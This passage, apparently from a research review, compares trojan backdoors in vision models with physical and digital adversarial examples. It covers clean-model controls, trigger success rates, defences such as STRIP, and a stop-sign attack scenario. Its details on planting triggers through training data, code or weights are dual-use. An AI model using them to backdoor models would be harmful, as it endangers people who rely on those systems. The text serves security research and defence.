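If clean models have weaknesses like these, a published "trojan" might work because of the trigger itself, not because someone tampered with the model. Wang and Zhao tested this for attacks on knowledge distillation, a way of shrinking models by training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers. In these attacks, the trojan is in the teacher, and the attacker hopes the student will inherit it.

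An earlier method, ADBA, computes its trigger much as one would compute a universal perturbation. Wang and Zhao tested ADBA's trigger on a clean teacher model and then on a trojaned one. They ran the same test on their own method, BackWeak, which searches for a trigger that has almost no effect on a clean model. The attack success rate here is the share of pictures from other classes that the model gives the attacker's label.

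| Method and pictures | Success, clean teacher | Success, trojaned teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher | Clean accuracy, trojaned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41% | 97.64% | 90.63% | 73.75% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.89% | 99.97% | 90.63% | 87.97% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.18% | 90.09% | 74.09% | 27.34% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.76% | 99.92% | 74.09% | 71.72% |

On CIFAR-10, tampering with the model raised ADBA's success rate by about 3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 17 points. Reporting only the 97.64% success rate would credit the trojan with an effect that the trigger had almost entirely on its own. Trojaning the teacher also didn't raise the trigger's success rate on one student trained with the most common form of distillation, where it was 95.64% with a clean teacher and 91.62% with a trojaned one. In the same comparison, the success rate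 of BackWeak's trigger rose from 3.73% to 97.50%.

ADBA's results are different on ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes. The trigger had no effect on the clean teacher, so the pattern alone can't explain the 90% success rate. But the tampering badly damaged the model, which classified only 27% of ordinary pictures correctly. The trigger also raised the trojaned teacher's average score for the attacker's label by only about 18 points, so the model may have been giving that label to many pictures without it. Checking for this requires showing the trojaned model the same pictures without the trigger, because a clean-model control would miss it.

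Wang and Zhao had to rebuild ADBA because its code wasn't public, and they compared it with their own method, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Their results with weaker versions of the ADBA trigger support the same conclusion, though. As they reduced the trigger's effect on a clean teacher to zero, its success on the trojaned teacher fell from 98% to 8%.

BackWeak's usual trigger is a computed pattern, limited so that it rarely fools a clean model. Its test with a plain white square, five pixels wide, is better evidence that an attacker can choose the trigger freely. The square raised a clean teacher's average score for the attacker's label by 0.6 points, and after the tampering it succeeded 98.5% of the time. This is consistent with an older control by Gu and colleagues, in which a yellow square did far more damage to a trojaned sign detector than to a clean one.

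*GHOSTSPLAT* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a control that separates the two explanations. The trojan is in a model that builds a three-dimensional scene from a few photographs. When a faint striped pattern covers the photographs, the trojaned model adds a coloured object that was not in the original scene. Across 200 scenes, the pattern produced the object 96.5% of the time in the trojaned model and never in the untampered public model.

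When the researchers changed the spacing of the trigger's stripes, the success rate fell to 1%, and when they swapped the pattern's horizontal and vertical axes, it fell to 1.5%. Shifting the stripes sideways left it at 19%, so the model had learned this specific pattern, with a little tolerance for variation. The trigger was digital, and the researchers leave physical capture as an open question.

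A control test should record what kind of error the clean model makes, as well as how often it fails. *When the World Lies* (2026) covers trojans in world models, which predict the results of actions so that a controller can choose between them. In one simulated reaching task, the trigger reduced a clean system's success rate from 81% to 52% but didn't push the system towards the attacker's chosen action. Counting every failed task as a successful attack would therefore have wrongly suggested that the clean system contained a trojan.

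The same control would help with a stronger claim by Abad and colleagues. They repaired trojaned models until the original trigger worked only 8% to 21% of the time, then computed new changes to imitate the trigger's internal signal, which succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. They conclude that the repair removed the trigger and left the trojan. That may be right, but they computed a separate change for each picture and allowed it to be fairly large. Such changes often fool clean models too, and their main results don't include the same search on a clean model, so some of the 74% to 87% could be ordinary adversarial vulnerability.

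All of these tests used digital triggers. Fewer controls have used real objects, but Qian and colleagues' filmed T-shirt and Zhou and colleagues' blue mug each passed one.

### The attacks side by side

The table compares physical trojan triggers with physical adversarial examples, and both with purely digital adversarial examples. "Measured" means an experiment tested the point, even if only on research models. "Argued" means the point is based on how the attack works or on someone's reasoning.

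| | Trojan with a physical trigger | Physical adversarial example | Digital adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the model is in use, as a rule, and again in the scene (argued) | Once the model exists, in the scene (argued) | Once the model exists, on the image file (argued) |
| Access needed | Training data, code or weights, then the scene (argued) | Weights or a similar model, then the scene (measured) | Weights, queries or a similar model, then the image file (measured) |
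| Who can use the object | Often people the attacker never photographed, with uneven success (measured) | Anyone can put up a sticker, but printed glasses are made for one wearer (argued) | Nobody needs an object, only access to the file (argued) |
| Visibility | Visible, but can be an ordinary object (measured) | Usually a visible pattern, sometimes disguised (measured) | Can be too faint to see (measured) |
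| Robustness to viewpoint | From about 5% to nearly 100% across experiments (measured) | Also varies widely, and some patterns fail at certain distances (measured) | Not an issue, because the change enters after capture (argued) |
| Transfer to other models | Clean models mostly ignore the trigger (measured) | Poor on production cars (measured) | Often good between models trained on the same data (measured) |
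| Defence | Checking data, models and inputs, with weak results for everyday objects (measured) | Retraining on computed patches might help (argued) | Retraining on computed patches helps (measured) |

The access row for trojans covers several kinds of access. *SoK* (2025), a review of trojan defences, treats data, code and weights as separate routes of attack, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack uses only the code. The malicious code sits in the part of the training software that calculates the loss, so the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. This requires less access than running the whole training process, but somebody still has to accept the code.

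Gao and colleagues write that trojans are more robust to viewpoint and lighting than adversarial examples because the attacker has full control over the trigger. Their claim about viewpoint is stronger than the one in the table. An attacker can pick a large, plain object and train the model on many views of it. But nobody in the studies covered here filmed a trojan trigger and an adversarial pattern in the same scenes, and the results for each type of attack vary more than any plausible gap between the two types. For example, Xue and colleagues' ordinary trojans mostly failed in a difficult scene, while ShapeShifter's printed stop signs usually produced the chosen label indoors. The claim may hold for carefully trained trojans, but not for trojans in general.

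Transfer means something different for each attack. An adversarial pattern transfers if it fools a model that the attacker didn't use to compute it. A trojan trigger is supposed to work only on models that contain the trojan, but the poisoned data can carry the trojan into every model trained on it. For example, Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses worked as a trigger with three different networks.

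The two attacks are similar, but their defences overlap only partly. Tao and colleagues found that STRIP, which blends incoming pictures to look for triggers, reliably caught natural patches on only three of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Retraining a small-image classifier on patches computed against it worked much better, reducing the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% while lowering clean accuracy by about 2 points. Retraining did not reduce the success rate of mixed half-images, which stayed at 100%.

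Checks on incoming images are attractive because the owner doesn't need to know the model's history. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) proposes one that removes triggers using only the model's outputs, without its weights or any clean images. In principle, such a check could also catch some adversarial patches, since it depends on how the model behaves rather than how the weakness arose, but STRIP's results with natural patches are a reason to doubt this.

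### One stop sign, one type of car

Suppose an attacker wants one particular stop sign to be misread as a speed limit by one type of car.

A physical adversarial example would let the attacker wait until the cars were on the road. The attacker would mainly need a pattern that works on the car's own sign-recognition system. An outsider normally doesn't have that system's weights, so they would have to develop the pattern on another model and rely on it transferring. Such transfer rarely worked when Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from production cars, and making a car mistake one sign for another may be harder still. An attacker who failed could try a different pattern, but success with one type of car would be weak evidence that the pattern would work on another.

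With a trojan, unlike a physical adversarial example, the harder part comes before release. The attacker would need some influence over the training data, code or weights before the manufacturer finished the model, or before a later update. The trojan would then have to survive any retraining and testing. If it did, the roadside part would be easier, because the trigger could be an ordinary object and the attacker wouldn't have to compute a pattern for the car. The camera would still have to capture the trigger clearly enough at the right distances, and a car that stores signs could still retain one correct detection.

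A trojan is also poorly suited to attacking a single sign. Every car with the trojaned model would respond to any stop sign with a similar object on it, so the trigger would have to be rare enough not to reveal the trojan. This would be an advantage if the attacker wanted to affect many signs over several years, since one successful act of tampering could work for all of them.

A digital adversarial example is the least suited to changing how every car of a given type reads one sign. It requires access to the images inside a car as they pass from the camera to the classifier. That access would let the attacker change how that car reads any sign, but it wouldn't affect other cars.

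The table can't settle which attack is more likely to succeed, because the published success rates start from different points. For a trojan, the overall chance is a product:

$$P(\text{misread})=P(\text{planted in the released model})\times P(\text{misread}\mid\text{planted})$$

Experiments with triggers measure the second factor, how often the trigger works once the trojan is in the model. The researchers train the model themselves, so the first factor, the chance that the trojan is there at all, is 1. Suppose a planted trojan makes the car misread the sign on 95% of approaches. If the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it into the released model, the attack succeeds a little less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 2, it succeeds about 48% of the time. The 95% is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

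A better trigger can't make up for this, because raising its success rate from 95% to 100% would raise the overall chance in the first case only from 0.95% to 1%. The overall chance depends far more on who can add data to the training set, who reviews the code and who handles the weights, and no experiment on trigger objects examines any of that for a car manufacturer.

Success rates for adversarial examples are also conditional, usually on the attacker knowing the model's weights. Researchers have tested attacks without that knowledge by computing patterns on public models and trying them on cars they had no inside knowledge of. The equivalent test for trojans would be an authorised attempt to get a harmless trigger past a manufacturer's real data checks and release process. None of the studies covered here reports such a test.
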